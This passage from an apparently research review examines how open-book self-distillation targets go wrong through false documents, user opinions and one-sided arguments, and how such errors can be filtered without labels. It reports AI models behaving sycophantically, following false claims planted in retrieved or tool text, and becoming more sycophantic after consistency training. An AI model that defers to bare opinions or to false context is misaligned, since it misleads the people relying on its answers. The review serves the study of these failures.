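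The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Over all the older events, the "check, then use the passage" prompt raised o4-mini's rate of planted answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. On a subset of recent events, a prompt that simply gave the passage priority raised the rate in all five models tested, and adding a check lowered it somewhat, so the check was not the cause of the increase. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. On older events, it lowered accuracy by less than a point when the passage was true. Trainers have some control over this problem because they write the teacher's prompt. Telling the teacher to defer to the document is a natural choice, but it exposes the targets to every error in the document.

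In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge, then showed it a passage anyway. The model chose the answer it had earlier endorsed 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. The questions came from sets in which sources support more than one answer, so when the model abandoned its earlier answer, it was not always abandoning a correct one. The model also had trouble setting aside its own knowledge. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was an implausible contradiction.

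Noisy documents do much less harm than false ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) degraded the passages for 1,000 questions while mostly keeping them answerable, and the share of given answers that were exactly correct fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. The failure in the title occurred when a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one in an otherwise genuine passage.

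### Where each simple rule fails

A trainer might settle these conflicts with a fixed rule, either "trust the document" or "trust memory". Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) provide a test of both rules in *When Context Misleads*. They ran five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets with correct documents and three with false ones. In the prompt, they warned the models that the context might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. Each range covers the five models.

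| Dataset | Documents | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Correct | 24–32% | 77–94% |
| KILT-NQ | Correct | 33–39% | 61–75% |
| TriviaQA | Correct | 62–70% | 77–90% |
| ConflictBank | False | 39–61% | 11–28% |
| NQ-Swap | False | 60–92% | 18–49% |
| CounterFact | False | 73–93% | 10–46% |

"Trust memory" does badly on the first three datasets. SQuAD questions refer to specific paragraphs, and no model could answer more than a third of them closed-book. Having the document in the context does just as badly on the other three datasets, where 57.9% of the answers repeated the false document and 25.8% were correct, despite the warning.

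A model can correct a bad document from memory only if it knows the answer, so closed-book accuracy also limits how many of these errors it can fix. Jin and colleagues built a method that compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document and shifts the output towards one or the other. With Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy on CounterFact from 10.0% to 75.4%, but it reached only 50.2% on ConflictBank, where closed-book accuracy was 56.4%. It lowered accuracy by at most four points on the datasets with correct documents.

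CounterFact probably overstates how well a model's memory can correct false documents, since it consists of facts that models tend to know. But people use open-book targets mainly to teach a model what it does not know. Closed-book accuracy on the 2025 disaster questions was zero, so memory could not have corrected any false article.

### Weighing the document against memory

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can be right everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often the documents are right. To test this they built GRACE, a benchmark that holds the question fixed and changes only the context. The contexts are sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and each question comes in four versions:

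- The facts are right.
- One fact needed for the answer is missing.
- A wrong fact replaces the right one.
- The right and wrong facts both appear.

The closed-book answer is the same in all four cases, so any change in the open-book answer comes from the context. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. The reported score is the average multiplied by 100.

With Qwen3.5-35B, "trust the document" scored 71.1 when the document's facts were right and −66.7 when they were wrong. If a share *f* of the contexts is right, the rule's expected score is 71.1*f* − 66.7(1 − *f*). "Trust memory" scored about −1 at every *f*, because the model's closed-book answers were right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%. Trusting the document is therefore the better rule on these questions only when *f* is above about 0.48.

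Some of the wrong facts were absurd because the generator used George Washington as its default wrong answer. It listed him among the children of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Even so, when Qwen could use both the provided facts and its own knowledge, it scored lower on the George Washington contexts (−73.3) than on the other wrong ones (−61.7).

One alternative to a fixed rule has the model write short notes about the question from its own knowledge, in six separate runs. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then receives the question, the context and the notes, and reports separately what the context supports, what its own knowledge supports and whether they conflict. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, and picks the most probable one if that probability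 exceeds one half. Otherwise it abstains. One half is the break-even point because an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

The prior enters at the selector. Let π be the probability that an answer drawn from the context is right in the collection at hand, and π₀ the same probability in the selector's training data, which was 0.25. For every candidate that comes from the context, the method adjusts the odds:

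new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the selector gives a context answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. Adjusting for a collection where 90% of contexts are right multiplies the odds by 27 and raises the probability to 0.95, so the system can give that answer. Adjusting for a collection where only 10% are right divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability to 0.18, so the system must use another candidate or abstain.

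Writing the notes recovers knowledge that a wrong context would otherwise suppress. On questions Qwen could answer closed-book, its accuracy when given a wrong context was 8.2% without the notes and 67.0% with them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the notes raised accuracy from 12.0% to 32.2%.

Pham Van and Tran also counted unwarned wrong answers, where the short answer is wrong and the output flags no conflict between context and memory. On wrong contexts, these fell from 69.2% to 11.1% of cases for Qwen and from 26.4% to 14.1% for Llama. The comparison favours the new method because the ordinary reader outputs only a short answer and cannot give a warning. About half of the wrong answers Qwen still gave, and 38% of Llama's, carried a warning, which implies that both models were still wrong on 22% to 23% of wrong contexts. So Qwen made far fewer errors, while most of Llama's improvement came from adding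 warnings to answers that were still wrong. The system also raised false alarms on 12.7% (Qwen) and 14.2% (Llama) of right contexts.

Someone making targets without labels can't get π from the model's answers and has to estimate it by checking a sample of documents against external evidence. The notes' probabilities and the selector were also trained on answers known to be right or wrong. Outside GRACE, the selector's probabilities could be far off. With Llama on a set of altered passages, it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's closed-book answers were mostly wrong, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary reader.

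The gain also shrinks as the documents improve. For Qwen, the system beat the best fixed method by 25.8 points when a quarter of the contexts were correct, but by only 1.5 points, too few to distinguish from zero, when 99% were correct. A trainer with a good collection therefore loses little on average by trusting it, and all of that loss comes from the few false documents.

The size of the disagreement between open-book and closed-book answers does not help to choose between them. AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes the output more strongly towards the context when the context changes the model's probabilities more. When given wrong contexts for questions that Llama could answer closed-book, AdaCAD answered wrongly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary reader. AdaCAD's push was no weaker when the model's closed-book answer was right. The distillation loss has a similar weakness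 because it also grows with the disagreement.

### One false document, many wrong targets

Self-distillation usually draws many questions from each document, which makes a false document worse than an equal number of misreadings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainer has 1,000 documents and writes 30 questions that depend on the main claim of each. If 20 of the documents are false and the model reads every document perfectly, 600 of the 30,000 target answers, or 2%, are wrong. The same number are wrong if all the documents are true but the model misreads them on 600 questions at random. With random misreadings, the average document has less than one wrong target and more than 29 right ones, so if the model gets a flood's death toll wrong once, its other answers about that flood mostly contradict the error. A false document makes all 30 of its targets wrong. If it gives the wrong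 death toll, the answers about how many people died, whether the flood was the worst of the decade and whether it killed more people than the previous one will all be wrong in ways that are consistent with each other.

Sampling the teacher again does not help, because each new answer draws on the same false document. The student is trained on consistent answers, so there is no reason to expect it to learn a false claim less well than a true one. It may also extend the error to questions outside its training set, since students can apply what they have learned to indirect questions.

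## Errors from opinions in the context

Text in the context can change a model's answer without offering any evidence for the new one. For example, a model that answers B when asked "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4" may switch to A if the user adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" This shift towards an opinion that the user or the prompt expresses without evidence is called sycophancy. The user's line comes from a training prompt in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025).

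Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat sycophancy as the failure of an invariance:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to it, and *g* changes only the opinion the user expresses. A model that answers B with and without the user's opinion meets the condition. So does a model that answers A both times, because the condition doesn't depend on which answer is right.

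The usual target is the model's answer with the document, because the document gives the model facts it may lack. When the context adds only an opinion, the answer without it is usually the better target, since a bare opinion gives the model no facts.

### Training on the answer without the opinion

Consistency training uses that answer as the target. Irpan and colleagues compare two versions of it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

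1. Give the model a question with no opinion in it (the clean prompt) and record its answer.
2. Write a second version of the prompt in which the user prefers a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the second version.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it reads. It minimizes the average of ‖*h*(prompt with opinion) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖² over layers and positions, where *h* is the current model's activations and *h*₀ is those of the model before training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge. Irpan and colleagues first tried copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the prompt with the opinion. This raised how often the model avoided the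 user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

They tested both methods on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and compared them with two baselines. One fine-tunes the model on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. The other, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the clean answer more likely relative to the answer the model gave with the opinion in the prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed after the slash by its percentage accuracy with no opinion in the prompt.

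| Model | Untrained | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
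| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, BCT and ACT raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant and gained at most 3.2 points. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. (In separate experiments with different training data, the same methods made models better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.)

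When the prompt contained no opinion, BCT and ACT changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points in either direction. So the training mostly protects answers the model could already give, and there is little sign that it adds knowledge.

### Wrong answers become stable too

The clean answer is also the model's own, and nobody checks whether it is correct. If a model believes that Australia elected its first prime minister in 1977, consistency training teaches it to answer 1977 whether a user suggests 1950 or the correct year, 1901.

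Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good behaviour on the clean prompt, and note that, unlike an earlier method, it enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. But they did not split their sycophancy results by whether the clean answer was right. In their test the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a model could ignore every user's suggestion without lowering its score. The sycophancy test in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) has the same gap.

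In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested correct suggestions as well. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT and two related methods. One related method matches the model's attention patterns. The other, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

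Gemma's clean answers were correct 45% of the time and Llama's 53%, so about half of the BCT targets were wrong. The user suggested the correct answer on 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's target differed from the user's suggestion on 144 of those questions and Llama's on 114, so training pushed the models away from a correct answer in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues then took questions that the models answered wrongly on their own and added either the correct answer or a different wrong one as the user's opinion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by about the same amount. Across the methods, the drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 points.

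One variant of BCT used an answer key to keep correct targets, correct wrong targets when the user's suggestion was right, and drop the other wrong ones. The resulting model followed correct suggestions more often than one trained with plain BCT, but it also followed wrong suggestions more often. Training with the answer key therefore did not teach the model to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

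The protection was also narrower than the headline figures suggest. Gupta and colleagues always put the opinion before the question in training. When they tested with the opinion at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Varying the opinion's position in BCT's training examples made BCT work better on opinions at the end, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect on opinions at the start.

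Consistency training can increase sycophancy if the clean answers are already sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with models they had fine-tuned to be sycophantic. Sycophancy rose by a further 18.8 points on average after ACT and 10.0 points after BCT, though the BCT result is uncertain because sycophancy fell in about a third of the runs. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the training targets, because their models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. Among the Llama versions they compared, the increase was large in models without instruction tuning and close to zero in models with it, so the risk may be greatest when consistency training is done early in training.

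### When the opinion comes with evidence

A user may say "I think it's 1901" and then quote an encyclopedia. The model should ignore the bare opinion and use the quotation, but training against sycophancy can weaken its response to both.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two responses separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In one of their examples, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, the user questions this answer without giving a reason, and the model changes it to poet. In another, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, receives a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto, and correctly changes its answer to Bruch. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

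| Model | Gave up a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the user stated the note as a personal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Adding "I think" to the same evidence made every model less likely to use it. So these models gave unsupported opinions too much weight and also discounted good evidence when it was phrased as an opinion.

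Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train the models to resist pressure that came without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers 32.9 points less often after this training, but it also used reference notes to correct wrong answers 53.7 points less often. This trade-off did not appear on questions about obscure people and things, where the same training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

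Larger models show a similar link. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool result. The suggested answer was correct on half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% vs. 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer much less often (27% vs. 98%). System prompts that warned against sycophancy also tended to lower both rates.

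To test whether sycophantic models are trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Their explanation is that models revise their answers in response to claims in the context generally, and give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

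Retrieved text can also introduce unsupported claims into open-book targets. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a false claim more often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when the same claim came from the user. Models were especially likely to follow a claim that appeared as the output of a lookup tool. When the user and an external source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Deleting the user's opinion from the teacher's prompt therefore leaves much of the problem in place, and a false document can cause more errors than a user's opinion.

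### How far arguments move a model

Some questions have no answer key to show whether a model moved too far. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 public debates from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website and wrote neutral questions about them. They gave models human-written arguments for one side only, for both sides in a ratio of three to one, or for both sides equally. They ran five models on all the debates and four more on ten of the most divisive.

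Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. Given three arguments for removal and one against, it supported removal 93.3% of the time, but given three against and one for, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

A single argument could reverse a model's position. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, when it saw only arguments against the law. When one argument in favour was added, it gave a negative view only 6.7% of the time. This looks like an overreaction, since most of the arguments were still against the law, although one good argument can outweigh three poor ones.

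Models did not always follow the arguments. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the model's initial answers were on one side. For every model tested on the full set, one-sided arguments did not shift its answers on some issues. One-sided arguments against a TikTok ban even moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% towards supporting the ban.

Triedman and Shmatikov do not say how open-minded a model should be. But if a trainer used such answers as targets, the choice of arguments would largely determine what the student learned to say. The student could also stop declining to take sides. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to state a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. These refusals disappeared when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

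Removing all sensitivity to context would be a worse fault. If *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) held for every change *g*, adding a document could never change an answer, so open-book and closed-book answers would be identical and a model would learn nothing from self-distillation. The model that went from 0% to 91% on questions about recent disasters improved because the right article changed its answers.

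### Which context should supply the target

A workable rule is to have the teacher answer from a prompt that keeps all the evidence but leaves out bare opinions, and to use that answer as the target. A student that sees only the question then learns the facts, and a student that sees the question, the evidence and the opinions learns to use the evidence and ignore the opinions.

Removing only the opinion matters most when a message contains both an opinion and a good argument. Deleting the whole message would also remove the argument, and training on the model's answer to the remaining prompt would teach it to ignore both. If a message contains "I think it's 1901" and a quotation from an encyclopedia, the trainer needs to remove the opinion and keep the quotation.

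An opinion can itself be evidence if the person is often right. Gupta and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *a* without the opinion, and let *r* be the probability that the user's answer is right. With *K* options, the new probabilities are proportional to:

- *p*₀(*a*) × *r* for the answer the user suggests
- *p*₀(*a*) × (1 − *r*) / (*K* − 1) for every other answer

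Suppose a model gives 50% to B, 30% to A and 10% each to C and D, and the user suggests A. If such users are right 80% of the time, A should rise to about 84% and B should fall to 12%. If they are right 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four options, every probability should stay the same. The invariance condition is therefore correct for opinions no better than guesses, but too strict for opinions from people who know the subject.

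This also affects how to interpret the finding that correct suggestions lose their influence. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, regardless of which answer turns out to be right. "I believe the answer is B" offers the same support whether B is right or wrong, so a model with no other information has no reason to treat the two cases differently. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the user was right on only about 20% of questions, so ignoring the user was close to the best policy. The same policy would reduce accuracy with users who are usually right.

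Gupta and colleagues also trained models on targets sampled from this formula with *r* set to 0.8. This mostly made Gemma less resistant to wrong suggestions and did not make it better at picking out correct ones. Even if such training worked, the trainer would need a realistic value of *r*, which has to come from external labels, as does the share of correct documents in a collection.

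## Detecting a wrong open-book answer without labels

Without labels, a trainer can use four signals to look for wrong open-book answers and remove them before training: whether the model repeats the answer, whether other documents lead to the same answer, how much the document changed the answer's probability, and how the model rates the answer when asked. These signals measure correctness only indirectly, and each misses certain errors.

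### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two answerers take the same yes/no questions. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one's mistakes give no information about the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share *A* of the questions:

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If they agree on 82% of the questions, each is right on 90% of them, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This also assumes that they do better than guessing, since an accuracy of 10% gives the same figure. When they agree, they are right 0.81/0.82 = 98.8% of the time.

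If the two answerers' errors are not independent, their accuracy can be much lower at the same 82% agreement. Suppose both are right on 66% of the questions, both are wrong on 16%, and they split on 18%. They still agree on 82%. If each is right on half of the split questions, each has an accuracy of only 66 + 9 = 75%, and their shared answers are right 66/82 = 80.5% of the time. Two independent answerers with 75% accuracy would both be wrong on only about 6% of the questions, so the other 10 points come from correlated errors.

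Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell these cases apart. Agreement of 82% is compatible with any average accuracy from 9% to 91%, because the matching answers could all be wrong or all be right.

Agreement between two answers is stronger evidence that they are correct when the question has many possible answers. Two random misreadings of a death toll will rarely produce the same wrong number, but two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. Having more possible answers doesn't help if both answerers make the same mistake for the same reason.

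### Several answers from one document

The easiest check is to have the model answer several times from the same document and count how many answers match, which catches random errors. In a hypothetical example, a model answers yes/no questions from documents and gets each one wrong 20% of the time at random. If it answers each question eight times, at least five of the eight answers will be wrong on only about 1% of questions.

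Now suppose that the model misreads 20% of the documents in the same way every time and always reads the rest correctly. A single answer is still right 80% of the time, but all eight answers to each question agree, and 20% of the majority answers would be wrong even with more samples.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors. It compares the model's greedy answer, made by always choosing the most probable next token, with 15 randomly sampled answers. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and have the same meaning. False documents can easily cause these errors.

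### Training only when the teacher's answers agree

Stein and colleagues built their self-distillation method, GATES, around this signal. It works as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writes one maths question from each document.
2. The teacher answers each question eight times with the document. Questions on which fewer than five final answers match are dropped, which left 551 for training and 50 for testing.
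3. During training, the teacher answers each question another eight times. If at least four final answers match, the question passes the gate. Otherwise, it has no effect on training.
4. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's full worked solutions, but only those that end in the most frequent answer and do not mention the document.

A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, uses the teacher's probabilities to score each token of solutions the student writes itself. The student and teacher share all their parameters, so the teacher also changes during training.

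| Training | Accuracy on the 50 test questions | Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, most frequent of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 20.2% |
| GATES | 62.0% | 35.4% |
| GATES without the gate | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions | 54.0% | 32.3% |

The benchmarks give better evidence about the gate than the 50 test questions. The answer key for the test questions was itself made by taking the majority answer from eight attempts by the larger Qwen model, so it could contain errors that the two models share. The gate added 4.3 points on the benchmarks, which have ordinary answer keys.

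But that gain depends on how answers are counted. With one greedy answer per benchmark question, GATES scored 40.0% and fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions scored 40.3%. Stein and colleagues infer that the gate makes correct answers more consistent across samples but does little for the model's best single answer.

The version without the gate also benefited from filtering, because its training questions had already passed the five-of-eight check. Most of them would presumably have passed the four-of-eight gate too, at least early in training. If so, the gate helped mainly by removing solutions that disagreed with the majority, and we can learn little from the experiment about training on unfiltered questions.

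Even on these filtered questions, about three in ten of the teacher's answers were wrong. Some of the wrong answers were minority answers that the gate would remove, but the published figures do not show how many wrong majority answers remained.

Stein and colleagues also tried having the model write its own questions during training, but GATES reached only 29.8% on the benchmarks. The best version, which added a reward for matching the teacher's majority answer, reached 38.3%. They suggest that unfamiliar questions lead to more confident but wrong agreement, and that the reward corrects this. Their explanation is hard to accept, because the reward counts the majority answer as correct and would therefore reinforce it even when it is wrong.

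The worked solutions mattered more than the gate. Fine-tuning on final answers without the worked solutions lowered accuracy on the test questions from 46% to 10–12%.

### Answers from other documents and other phrasings

Comparing the model's answers from two documents can reveal that one document is wrong, if the documents were written independently. Suppose a trainer has two documents for each of 1,000 questions, and each set of documents is wrong on 50 questions. If the errors are independent, both documents will be wrong on only about two or three questions, and they will rarely give the same wrong answer. But if 30 of the errors come from press releases that both documents copied, those 30 wrong answers will match and pass the check.

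This check also removes correct answers when the second document is outdated or misread. Sources on the open web often contradict each other, so a trainer who kept only undisputed answers would lose many questions, including those where the model most needs a reliable source.

Rephrasing a question can reveal that a model has misread a document. If the model says floods killed 80 people in 2024, but says 200 when the question calls 2024 "the second year", it has misread the document at least once. Changing the order of the documents or the answer options can reveal similar mistakes. Rephrasing won't reveal an error in the document itself, because every phrasing will lead the model to the same false statement.

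### How much the document changed the answer's probability

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, measure how far an answer depends on the document. A small language model processes the answer twice, once with the document in its context and once without, and assigns a probability to each word. The perplexity of a word is one divided by its probability, so a word with a perplexity of 4,000 had a one-in-4,000 chance. If *P*_C is the average perplexity with the document and *P*_E is the average without it, the score is:

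ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−*r*)) − 1, where *r* = log(*P*_E / *P*_C)

This simplifies to (*P*_E − *P*_C) / (*P*_E + *P*_C). A score near 1 means the document made the answer much more likely, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely. The averages leave out words from the question and common words such as "the", whose probabilities would change little.

In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. The score uses only the words "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". Their average perplexity falls from about 3,978 with no document to 186 after a sentence about a scientist named David Baker who designs proteins, so the score is (3,978 − 186) / (3,978 + 186) = 0.91. With a sentence about an English footballer of the same name, the same answer scores about −0.9.

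In three experiments, Vankov and colleagues tested whether the score separates answers based on the document from answers that are not. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer based on the document scores higher than a randomly chosen answer that is not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

- For Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the article and one from memory. The AUC was 0.92.
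- For 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, they removed the two sentences that each question was about. The average score of the same answer fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the AUC was 0.93.
- When the context held three retrieved abstracts, removing the one that contained the answer lowered the score most in 89% of cases. The AUC was 0.88.

A much more expensive check, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each point of the answer with the document, had AUCs of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.91.

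ConSens can therefore help find answers that the model invented or added from memory. It is less reliable when a document covers the right topic but lacks the answer. In the second experiment, some answers still scored close to 1 after the key sentences were removed from the abstract, because the remaining text made the same technical terms more likely.

None of the experiments tested whether the answers were true, and a false document can raise the probability of a false answer as much as a correct document raises that of a true one. For example, with the passage that wrongly called Justin Fairfax attorney general, "attorney general" should get a high score and the true answer, "lieutenant governor", should get a low one. A filter that kept only high-scoring answers would keep the error and drop the correct answer.

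Correct answers that the model already knew also get low scores, since the document adds little. Dropping them does almost no harm, because the student already gives those answers without training.

### Asking the model whether its answer is right

A model can also rate its own answer. In a common version, called P(True), the trainer asks the model whether the answer is correct and measures the probability of "True" relative to "False". Alternatively, the model can state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".

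All three ratings depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open models rate every option in a set of multiple-choice questions, with the option shown either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the option was shown as the model's reply, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with percentages and 26.8 points with phrases. The gaps for GPT-5.2 were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. One would expect a sycophantic model to rate the user's answer higher instead.

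Only one of the four options could be right, so a coherent model's ratings would sum to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average sums ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the type of rating. When the options came from the user, the sums were lower, between 135% and 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a rating, which improved calibration without any training. It may help less with filtering, which depends on right answers ranking above wrong ones. If moving the answer lowered every rating by 15 points, a trainer who kept the top half would keep the same targets.

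*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested the ranking directly and compared P(True) with two simpler signals. Both use the probability of the chosen option relative to the others, but one averages the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and the other adds them up. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. The science questions come from school exams, and the misconception questions come from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common false beliefs.

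| Model | Questions | Average over tokens | Sum over tokens | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | Science | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Phi-2 | Misconceptions | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Science | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
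| TinyLlama-1.1B | Misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Keeping only the half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the highest P(True) lowered the error rate from 39.8% to 12.1% on the science questions, but only from 47.1% to 35.1% on the misconception questions. TinyLlama's AUC of 0.363 means that it tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones, so the same filter would have made its targets worse.

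The difference is likely because a model can notice a slip in its reasoning but has no basis for rejecting a false belief it learned in training. Phalod offers a similar interpretation and warns that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Changing the prompt's wording also moved a smaller Qwen model's AUC on the misconception questions from 0.548 to 0.620. Without labels, a trainer would not know which prompt to use.

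These were closed-book tests. To have a model rate an open-book answer, the trainer must also decide whether it should see the document while rating. If the document is false, a model that sees it may approve a false answer because the document supports it, which is also why the model gave that answer. Without the document, the model can rely only on its memory, which doesn't help with new facts.

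### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

Models tend to affirm whatever answer they are asked about when they know little about the subject. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the incompatible claim that he was born in 1990. Reading a claim seems to make it more plausible to the model.

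Their correction has the model write alternative answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the original rating by the total:

corrected confidence = *f*(*c*₀) / max(1, Σ *f*(*c*))

Here *f*(*c*) is the rating of claim *c*, *c*₀ is the original answer, and the sum covers the original and its alternatives. If the model gives 60% to each of five birth years, the total is 3.0 and the corrected confidence is 20%. If it gives 60% to 1980 and 0% to the other years, the total is 0.6, which is below 1, so the rating stays at 60%. A separate model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the original answer.

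Raw ratings often make poor filters because many are close to 100%. When Qwen3-8B rated its answers to trivia questions, any cut-off that let through a useful share of the right answers also let through at least 24% of the wrong ones. Correcting the ratings spread them out and ranked right answers higher, even among answers originally rated 100%.

A model's rating of an answer only partly tracks how often it gives that answer. Qwen3-8B's most probable answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore average the corrected rating with the share of samples that give the same answer. This average was better calibrated with ten calls to the model than sample agreement alone was with 100.

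*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to state confidence that matches a similar comparison. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3.2-3B, comparing P(True) with the ratings of alternatives reduced the error from 0.161 to 0.065. Training reduced the error of the model's stated confidence from 0.170 to 0.050.

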